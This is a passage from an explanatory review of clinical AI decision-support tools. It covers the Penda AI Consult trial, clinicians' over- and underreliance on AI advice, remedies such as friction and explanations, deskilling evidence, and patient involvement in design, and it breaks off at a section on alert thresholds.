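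Two invented clinics show how this works. Failures are a fifth lower with AI at each of them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is rare | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is common | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

AI looks harmful in the combined row only because half of the AI group's patients went to clinic B, compared with a quarter of the others. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within each clinic. The trial's model did this by letting the underlying failure rate vary between clinics and between clinicians.

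The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and the trial's main analysis used it, but it is still uncertain. There were 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, which is very little information for judging how one clinician's patients would normally fare. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each small clinic's result towards the average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations. The adjusted ratio does not prove benefit, although the raw totals are not evidence of harm either. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the likely effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

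### What clinicians did with the red alerts

Clinicians in this trial fully followed only 19.5% of the red-alert advice that the panel reviewed. But the panel rated about 92% of that advice safe or mostly safe, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Of the 1,000 decisions on whether to follow the advice, the panel judged 716 unjustified.

Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so the figures don't show that they rejected good advice seven times in ten. They followed it fully in 195 cases. Even if the panel had judged all 427 of these decisions unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been cases where clinicians followed only part of the advice. The panel therefore found at least half of all partial responses unjustified.

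The panel also judged from records, which may omit things the clinician knew, such as that a patient couldn't afford a test, had refused an injection or had already left. Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being important. A request for a fuller history, for example, may make no difference to the treatment. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong. Some of the advice that clinicians passed over may have been appropriate but unhelpful.

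Even with these allowances, the trial shows a limit to what fit can do. The red alerts appeared at the right moment and blocked the screen until the clinician responded, so almost nobody can have missed them, yet clinicians did not act on all the advice. Unlike the coached period of the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use may have weakened the effect on patients. Penda's usual audits and feedback continued for both groups.

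The comparison group may also have been unusually good. The trial started four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. All of them could have used the button version in 2024. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the falling rate of first-check red alerts suggests, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

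The trial's researchers offer a simpler explanation for the missing patient benefit. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many people who come to primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves. A better decision about a cold rarely changes how the patient feels two weeks later. Managing high blood pressure better may prevent a stroke, but long after the 14-day follow-up.

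### Two tools that fitted the day less well, or only in part

Doctors' use of a good tool can fall when they have to open it themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of SHAKED, which combines several LLMs to advise emergency doctors. Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

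The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that effect were constant, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes the falling use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, but shifts did not get longer between the first and fourth weeks, so something else must explain the decline from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool was good for. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology.

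At Penda, use of the button rose over eight months while clinical champions encouraged it, but in the emergency department use fell by more than half in one month. In both places, clinicians were least likely to open the tool when they were rushed or confident. A tool that runs automatically avoids this problem, although it would interrupt clinicians in an emergency department.

Saving time is another kind of fit, and the German and Norwegian trial ALLIANCE tested a tool that saved a lot of time. The tool, Prof. Valmed, is an LLM approved in Europe for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians to diagnose three written cases of rare rheumatic disease with either the tool or their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also gives the physicians'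 accuracy before they looked anything up.

| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Correct first choice, before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three choices | 49.2% | 39.2% |

Prof. Valmed more than halved the time physicians took but did not change their accuracy. Its users listed the correct diagnosis among their three choices more often, but with only about 120 answers in each group, the difference could be chance. The tool alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so physicians had little to gain from its advice. Only about a quarter of them were rheumatologists, and all three diseases were rare, so results could differ for more ordinary cases. Four in five users said they would use the tool again.

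Saving two minutes per case is useful. A physician could spend them examining the patient, and reaching the same accuracy in half the time helps an overbooked clinic. But the tool's popularity doesn't show whether diagnoses improved. Similarly, the NHS evaluation of AI for chest scans found that staff valued the tools but the gain in patients' health was negligible.

### What a decisive trial would need

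Penda's experience supports the claim that fit changes what clinicians do. Penda moved AI Consult out from behind a button so that it checked every visit. Together with coaching, this halved the share of visits left in red and reduced errors in the notes. Patients may also benefit, but this is unproven. No study has isolated the effect of fit either. Penda never ran both versions at the same time, and it changed the model's instructions, the model's speed and the coaching for clinicians as it went.

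A trial could separate these by giving clinicians the same model in four ways, with a fifth group working without it.

| | No coaching | Coaching and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opened with a button | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Runs by itself | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of fit, and comparing the columns would show the effect of coaching. If group 3 did no better than group 1, the benefit Penda saw in March 2025 would seem to have come from coaching. Clinicians would need to be new to AI Consult. The researchers should balance the groups within each clinic to prevent most of the imbalance behind the puzzling totals in 2025. They should also count tests done, medicines dispensed and referrals completed, since notes may improve without any of these changing.

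The main difficulty is the number of patients a trial needs. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that gives advice. The table uses the same rule of thumb as for the chatbot trial, then multiplies the result by 1.5, as Agweyu and colleagues did, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

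| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2% | 1% | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, down by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 16,500 |
| Hospital admission or death, down by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 84,000 |
| Treatment failure in sicker patients, down by a quarter | 8% | 6% | 3,900 |

Trial co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a study would need 139,000 people, which is the same order of magnitude as the third row. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could find enough patients, but phoning them all twice would be expensive, and its routine calls reached fewer than four in ten patients.

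The last row uses invented rates to illustrate a cheaper trial. Researchers could enrol only patients whose temperature, pulse, breathing or oxygen level was abnormal on arrival, as the baby's heart rate was. Staff take these measurements before the clinician makes any decision, so the tool could not influence who entered the trial. Failures would be more common in this group, and better decisions would be more likely to prevent them. The result would not apply to the many people with colds, but a tool like AI Consult is unlikely to help them much.

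Even this trial might fail to show that the background version saves more patients than the button version, because the difference in effect between two forms of a tool will usually be smaller than the difference between using the tool and not using it. It would be reasonable to compare all four forms on what clinicians do, and to compare patients' health only between the best form and no tool.

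## Does a smooth fit make clinicians rely on the tool too much?

When Penda replaced AI Consult's button with a check that runs automatically, clinicians no longer had to decide whether to ask for advice. This helped with cases that looked familiar but weren't. But deciding whether to consult a tool also gives a clinician a moment to form her own view. A tool that fits smoothly into the working day may remove that moment, so a design that corrects underreliance could cause overreliance.

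### Blending in and slowing down

*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) argued that decision support tools should blend into clinical routines. Almost all such tools had worked in the laboratory but failed in practice, and researchers blamed poor fit with clinical work. Yang and colleagues therefore built a tool that writes the slides for meetings where clinicians already make decisions about patients, and placed the model's prognosis discreetly on a slide. They took the idea from "unremarkable computing", in which technology becomes important by supporting people's routines without demanding attention. Their field evaluation suggested that clinicians were more likely to come across and welcome such a tool, but it did not measure what clinicians do when the prognosis is wrong.

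In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues argued for deliberately adding friction to AI tools. They borrowed the idea of a "cognitive forcing function" from research on medical error, where it might be a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis. In an AI tool, it might require users to give their own answer before seeing the tool's. In their experiment, such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they performed worse. The steps mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were members of the public making choices about food, so the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would respond the same way.

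Yang and colleagues worried that clinicians would not see the advice at all, while Buçinca and colleagues worried that users would see it but not weigh it.

### What trained physicians did with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. They could choose whether to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which resembles everyday use of a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

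| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. If the reasoning score averages all six cases, and both groups scored the same on the unaltered ones, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. If, in addition, only the physicians who consulted the chatbot were affected, their loss on those cases was about 40 points.

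The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that faulty advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Real tools are also rarely wrong half the time. But these physicians did not have to look at the advice, and they had more training in its weaknesses than most doctors get.

Radiologists have shown the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

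| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The run of ten good suggestions resembles, on a small scale, what happens when a reliable tool becomes part of routine work.

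Studies that use a tool's natural errors need more caution, because the cases a model gets wrong may be hard for everyone. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians did much worse on cases the AI had misjudged, but they did about as badly on those cases without an AI prediction. Planted errors largely avoid this problem.

Few researchers have tested advice that arrives during a consultation, which is the smoothest fit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient and forming hypotheses. The results also included a sign of overreliance.

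### When the outcomes contradict the tool

Supporters of a smooth fit could reply that clinicians will learn a tool's faults from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

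The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero.

| | Drug that works: "high" label | "Low" label | Useless drug: "high" label | "Low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
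| Physicians' rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices help explain why they did not correct their mistake after seeing the evidence. With the drug that worked, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. About 19 of the "high" patients and 14 of the "low" ones would then recover, so the labels seemed right because the physicians had treated more of the "high" patients.

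With the useless drug, the average physician would see about 16 treated "high" patients recover and only about five untreated ones. Both groups recovered at the same rate, but she had left few patients untreated for comparison. Vinas and colleagues found that the more often physicians gave the useless drug, the more effective they thought it was.

If a hospital tool labels some patients as low risk and staff watch them less closely, staff will find fewer problems in those patients, which seems to confirm the label.

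The experiments are artificial, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians had no knowledge of the disease, no other details about the patients and no reason to think the system was untested. They were also judging a treatment, not making a diagnosis. Even so, they received immediate and complete feedback on every patient, which clinicians rarely get at work.

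### When ignoring right advice costs more

The evidence on brain scans supports the opposite worry, that clinicians rely on AI too little. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024; published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries to judge whether head CT scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read the same 50 scans in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

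Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, and they tended to reject right advice when they were unsure. This doesn't mean that they were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. For a yes-or-no question, every final mistake belongs to one of the two kinds:

share of cases wrong = *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *o*

Here *p* is the share of cases with right advice, *u* is the share of right advice that clinicians reject, and *o* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The tool gave right advice on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong advice on the other 10. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of the right advice and follows 40% of the wrong advice. She makes six mistakes of underreliance and four of overreliance, even though she is more than twice as likely to follow wrong advice as to reject right advice. If those rates stay the same,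 a more accurate tool will make underreliance a larger share of her mistakes, because it gives wrong advice less often.

Underreliance was also more common than overreliance in *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by only two percentage points, and they relied on the advice appropriately well under half the time, mostly because they disregarded it when it was right. Similarly, the Kenyan clinicians disregarded correct red alerts, and the dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's correct answer.

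So clinicians are prone to both errors, and a remedy that reduces one may increase the other.

### What each remedy does to both errors

**Explanations and annotations.** Annotations reduced underreliance on the tool when clinicians read brain scans, particularly in the harder cases with bleeding. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct answer by 84% compared with reading unaided. It did not save significant time, probably because readers had to check what the annotations pointed to.

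Explanations have helped less when the advice is wrong. The Michigan heat maps did not significantly protect clinicians from biased models. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. Seeing explanations before forming their own view made users rely on the AI more.

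These results are consistent with each other if explanations work mainly by making advice more convincing, which helps hesitant readers when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. The effect also differs between people. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a study of ten sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but explanations helped some of them more than others.

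After their first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing physicians accuracy information reduces automation bias, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

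Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is about half the drop in scores that faulty advice caused in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different. The combined score doesn't show whether the cues made physicians reject more of the wrong advice, accept more of the right advice, or both.

This remedy may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, so the other three models had a good chance of detecting them. Models trained on similar text may share a real mistake and give it a green light.

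Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer is the remedy most associated with the friction school, and clinicians have now tried it with a failing tool. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it.

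Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). Their own unaided answers had not become less accurate, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline without being asked.

Here people who committed to an answer still gave way, while the dermatologists who had answered first mostly held on. The difference may lie in how sure they were. More than a third of the heart-sound participants were final-year medical students, and participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5. Deciding first protects an opinion only if the clinician has one worth defending. (The groups had 24 people each and always met the failing blocks in the same order, so tiredness might also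 have played a part.)

Clinicians can also benefit less from good advice if they decide before seeing the AI's output. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* concludes that clinicians gain more when they see the output alongside the case than when they judge the case first. Junior clinicians gain more than senior ones.

Qazi's physicians still relied too much on the AI after twenty hours of training, but the study had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the training helped. There is some evidence that plain warnings help. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings reduced its influence on them.

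| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Little protection, and sometimes more reliance | Mixed |
| Annotations on brain scans | Effect not clear | Reduced |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light | Overall score up, with the two errors not separated | Same |
| Deciding first | Less in lay people, no better with a failing heart-sound AI | Common where clinicians decide first |
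| Training or warnings | Warnings helped in invented tasks; training left a large effect | Rarely measured |

The right-hand column is weaker because most of these experiments aimed to reduce overreliance. A remedy that made clinicians distrust all of the tool's advice would look successful in a test that included only wrong advice.

### Why stated trust is a poor guide

In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable the AI had been and measured their attitudes to AI in general. Neither measure predicted how often a physician gave the drug or how strongly she followed the labels, although the researchers had expected physicians who trusted the AI more to follow it more. Hospitals may therefore not be able to monitor reliance with a questionnaire. After 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the labels, physicians still rated the AI 3.65 out of 5 on average,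 above neutral.

A null result from 105 people and one question about reliability can't rule out a weak link between trust and reliance. Vinas and colleagues also suggest that people may hold automatic attitudes that differ from those they report. But there are simpler reasons to expect the link to be weak. Trust is a general opinion, while reliance depends on the case, including how sure the clinician feels about this patient. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' confidence in their own answers fell at least as fast as their trust in the AI, although only the AI was failing. So someone who trusts a tool less than before can still follow it, because she is also less sure of her own judgment.

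Clinicians can also become more comfortable with a tool without performing better. AICare, which shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors drive it, is part of the record systems of the Chinese hospitals that helped design it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) had 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians work with and without it. With the tool, they found the work less demanding and were more confident, but they were no more accurate. Senior clinicians questioned the data behind the predictions and took slightly longer over the tasks, while junior clinicians checked less and used the tool to structure their thinking. A satisfaction survey would have missed both the lack of improvement in accuracy and the difference in checking.

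Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gaube in which novices followed wrong AI advice even though they said they were sceptical of it.

### Deskilling and the colonoscopy study

Overreliance could also do harm after the tool is gone, because clinicians may have lost skills while using it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video from the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these with unaided examinations from before the AI was introduced.

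In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the lower rate reflects lost skill, they missed adenomas in about 39 of these patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

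In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the difference is a skilling effect, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Anything else that changed between the two periods could explain it. Critics pointed to workload, since the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and rushed doctors find less. The patients may have differed too. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the rate without it in the first period. The AI should have raised the rate, so either the doctors had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients and working conditions had changed.

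Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Doctors might instead have become less watchful because they were used to having the AI mark growths. That might reverse within days of switching the AI off, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A trial that included doctors who stop using the tool, as the double wedge does, could show which had happened.

The worry for trainees is that they will never learn to diagnose on their own. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes concerns that learners will use chatbots to get answers and stop generating their own lists of possible diagnoses. Much of this concern comes from opinion pieces and surveys.

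Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that US hospitals are starting to introduce safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's may help preserve diagnostic skill, although it makes diagnosis slower and did not improve accuracy in their experiment. A hospital could also deliberately do what the Polish centres did, by keeping a share of examinations free of AI and tracking each doctor's detection rate on them. It would need to start before the tool arrives to have a baseline for comparison.

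### When friction is worth its cost

The formula for the two kinds of error also shows when friction pays. Suppose that making clinicians decide first cuts the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 20%, but raises the share of right advice they reject from 10% to 15%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the number of mistakes per 100 cases would be:

| Tool is right in | Without friction | With friction |
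|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| 80% of cases | 16 | 16 |
| 60% of cases | 22 | 17 |

In general, friction reduces mistakes only if

(fall in *o*) ÷ (rise in *u*) > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If a tool is right 95% of the time, friction has to reduce how often clinicians follow its wrong advice by 19 percentage points for every point it reduces how often they follow its right advice, just to break even. Few remedies could do that if clinicians meet them on every case. The figures are invented, and all mistakes are weighted equally. If following a wrong all-clear does much more harm than a needless test, friction can be worthwhile even for more accurate tools than this calculation suggests.

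This is a reason to add friction only where the tool is weak or where a clinician's mistake would be serious. The German mammography study PRAIM did something close to this, with a safety net that prompted radiologists to reconsider only a few thousand scans out of hundreds of thousands. The same approach would suit known weak spots, such as a group of patients for whom the tool performs worse.

Friction unrelated to the accuracy of the advice mostly lowers use. An extra click deters clinicians from seeing good and bad advice alike, and emergency doctors in the SHAKED study clicked less as their shifts wore on, when they probably most needed help. A smooth fit exposes clinicians to more of the tool's advice, good and bad, so it is safer the more accurate the tool is on the hospital's own patients.

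Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that tools should give clinicians information to reason with, instead of a verdict to accept or reject. They also argue that ordinary tools are most accurate on easy cases, where experts don't need them. They showed 25 physicians cues about patients with sepsis, such as unusual features of the case or what colleagues had done, and had them think aloud to see how each cue affected their reasoning. Physicians used the cues to consider alternatives and resolve contradictions, and valued them most when they added something new. A wrong cue might still mislead physicians, but the study was not designed to measure this.

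Schlicker and colleagues instead conclude from their failing AI that hospitals and makers should watch for malfunctions themselves. A hospital can notice when a tool's share of abnormal results doubles from one month to the next, which a clinician seeing one patient at a time may miss.

Researchers mostly don't know what happens in real care. Strong and colleagues screened 17,463 records from 2015 to October 2025 and found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, many of them on reading images and other diagnostic tasks. Researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and they often discussed safety and accountability but rarely tested them. Most studies reported benefits, which depended on how well the tool fit the task and workflow, on training, and on whether trust matched the tool's abilities.

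The chatbot trial by Tao and colleagues was a rare attempt to look for overreliance in real consultations. Its comparison of doctors' notes was reassuring about whether they copied the chatbot's reports. But the trial doesn't show what doctors did when a report was wrong, because nobody recorded which reports were wrong.

A trial to settle this would compare three versions of one tool: one that shows its advice automatically, one that shows it after clinicians record their own answer, and one that shows it only when the tool is confident and disagrees with that answer. Researchers can't plant errors in real care, so a panel would have to establish the right diagnosis for every case, and the trial would have to be large enough to include many of the tool's own mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and the trial aims to detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong advice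 that clinicians follow. By the rule of thumb used for the earlier trials, each group would need about 364 pieces of wrong advice, which means 7,280 cases, or about 10,900 after allowing for differences between clinicians. That many cases would also be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of right advice that clinicians reject.

A trial of this size is feasible, since the LungIMPACT trial was several times larger. The main expense would be the panel. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool studies of clinicians working with LLMs and call for broadly similar trials in real workflows, with errors among the main outcomes. In the studies they reviewed, LLMs improved the quality of clinicians' documents, but about 26–36% of the documents still contained factual errors.

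## Can clinicians speak for patients and carers in the design?

Most of the people who have helped design diagnostic AI are clinicians, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it that way. A nurse answers the sepsis alert and a radiologist reads the marked mammogram, while the patient may never see the screen. A doctor has also met thousands of patients, whereas a patient adviser may know only one illness and one hospital. On this view, developers can learn what they need from clinicians.

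The opposing view is that patients and carers know things that clinicians never hear about, and that they bear different risks. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a patient may lose a day's pay because of it. People also use some tools without a clinician, such as a chatbot they consult at home about chest pain.

Clinicians may be able to speak for patients on some design decisions but not others. Few patients would care whether an alert appears before or after the doctor orders a test, but many would care how they are told that software found their tumour.

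### How often patients take part

Loftus, Balch and colleagues estimated in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (2024) that only 21 of about 10,880 articles on AI in healthcare (0.2%) described community involvement. Nabila El-Bassel concludes from this that over 99% of health innovations using AI were developed without consulting the people most affected (Columbia University, *Dr. Nabila El-Bassel*, 2026).

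In their review of 21 studies, Loftus and colleagues used "community" to mean settings outside academic hospitals, and an article qualified if its data came from such a setting. One study recruited healthy volunteers through online advertisements, and another analysed Twitter posts by American public insurance agencies. People from community settings helped to shape the model in only one study, where it looks for signs of child abuse in medical notes. Those people were paediatricians and child protection staff, so none of the 21 studies had patients as designers.

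The search would also have missed many projects that did involve patients. It found only articles with "community" or "rural" in the title or abstract, together with a form of "engage" or "involve", so it could easily have excluded a team working with patients at a university hospital. The total of 10,880 is also an estimate, and the search stopped in January 2023, before most work on LLMs.

Later counts are also low, though they measure different things. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, checked 45 recent papers on machine learning for cancer, and none reported involving patients or the public. Lang, King and colleagues (2022), in *How common is patient and public involvement (PPI)?*, found such involvement in 618 of 3,000 health research papers (20.6%) that *BMJ Open* published in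 2020. At that rate, about nine of the 45 cancer papers would have involved patients. However, *BMJ Open* requires a statement on patient and public involvement. Some of the cancer teams may have consulted patients without reporting it, although the reporting checklist that Smiley and colleagues used includes an item on involvement.

In the review by Rambach and colleagues, at most ten of the 37 projects included patients, carers or people representing them, often among groups such as pharmacists and managers. Carers took part less often than patients and clinicians, even in the co-designed cancer tools that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. These counts show at most that patients rarely appear in published accounts of how researchers built a diagnostic model.

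### What records leave out

Diagnosis depends heavily on what patients say. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. In 66 cases, this diagnosis agreed with the one they finally accepted. A model gets only the doctors' notes, though the result could still support the view that clinicians can speak for patients, since doctors took the histories.

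Armstrong and Winter (2026), in *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, write that doctors can closely measure pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries that supply the lungs), but patients also live with fatigue that is more than tiredness and with waking at night afraid that they can't draw breath. Armstrong works for a patient charity and a specialist hospital unit. The emPHasis-10 questionnaire, which grew out of interviews with patients, covers breathlessness and energy, but also confidence, independence and the effects on family and friends.

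The questionnaire measures the burden of the illness and does not diagnose it. It is relevant to diagnostic AI because a model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers choose. If they choose hospital admission, a patient who has stopped walking to the shop but hasn't yet been admitted is labelled healthy, and the model learns to label similar patients healthy too.

Armstrong and Winter's clearest example of a bad choice is an American algorithm that used healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients often incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so they had to be sicker to get the same risk score. Patients might have warned the developers that people can be very ill and still spend little on care, but researchers exposed the problem by analysing the algorithm.

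Armstrong and Winter also worry about whom clinicians believe. They borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "epistemic injustice", which covers both giving someone's word too little credit and leaving people without shared terms for their experience. If staff record a distressed patient as "non-compliant", a model trained on the notes will learn the label and not the distress. This is a serious argument against letting clinicians speak for patients, because the clinician who misjudged the patient would also be the one advising the developers. But Armstrong and Winter have not measured the problem. They plan next to ask patients, through the charity, whether the argument matches their experience.

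### What carers notice, and what they can get wrong

A carer can compare the patient with how he was last week, while a typical risk score compares him with other patients. Armstrong and Winter point out that carers of people with long-term illnesses often know about small changes in symptoms and daily function, and do much of the work that digital care creates, such as managing devices and responding to alerts. Armstrong and Winter give no figures for how often carers notice a decline before staff or software detect it.

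In children's intensive care, such knowledge gets lost because doctors often collect only enough information for the next decision, according to Collins and colleagues. Doctors mostly ask questions that test a diagnosis they already have in mind, and they face constant interruptions and sometimes a language barrier. Social history, including whether the family has unmet needs at home, is affected most. Collins and colleagues propose a history-taking chatbot that would let families add information at any time during the stay, perhaps starting in the emergency waiting room. A parent who remembers on the second night that the child had been staying on a farm could enter it then.

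Collins and colleagues leave open whether families would want to do this throughout the stay or only on admission, and doctors can't answer that for them.

Families' accounts can also mislead. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. In borderline cases, the odds of a change in its advice were almost 12 times as high when a patient's family or friends played down the symptoms (wide uncertainty range, 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

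Carers cannot always speak for patients either. Patients in children's intensive care range from infants to young adults, and a 17-year-old may not want her parents to read her answers about drugs or sex. Armstrong and Winter mention that patients may tell AI tools things they would not tell a clinician. If so, the plan to have families approve the chatbot's summary would need an exception for older children, who are the best people to say what that exception should be.

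### How many needless tests are worth one caught illness?

The choice of an alert threshold can be put as a number:

needless tests accepted per illness caught = extra false alarms ÷ extra ill patients found

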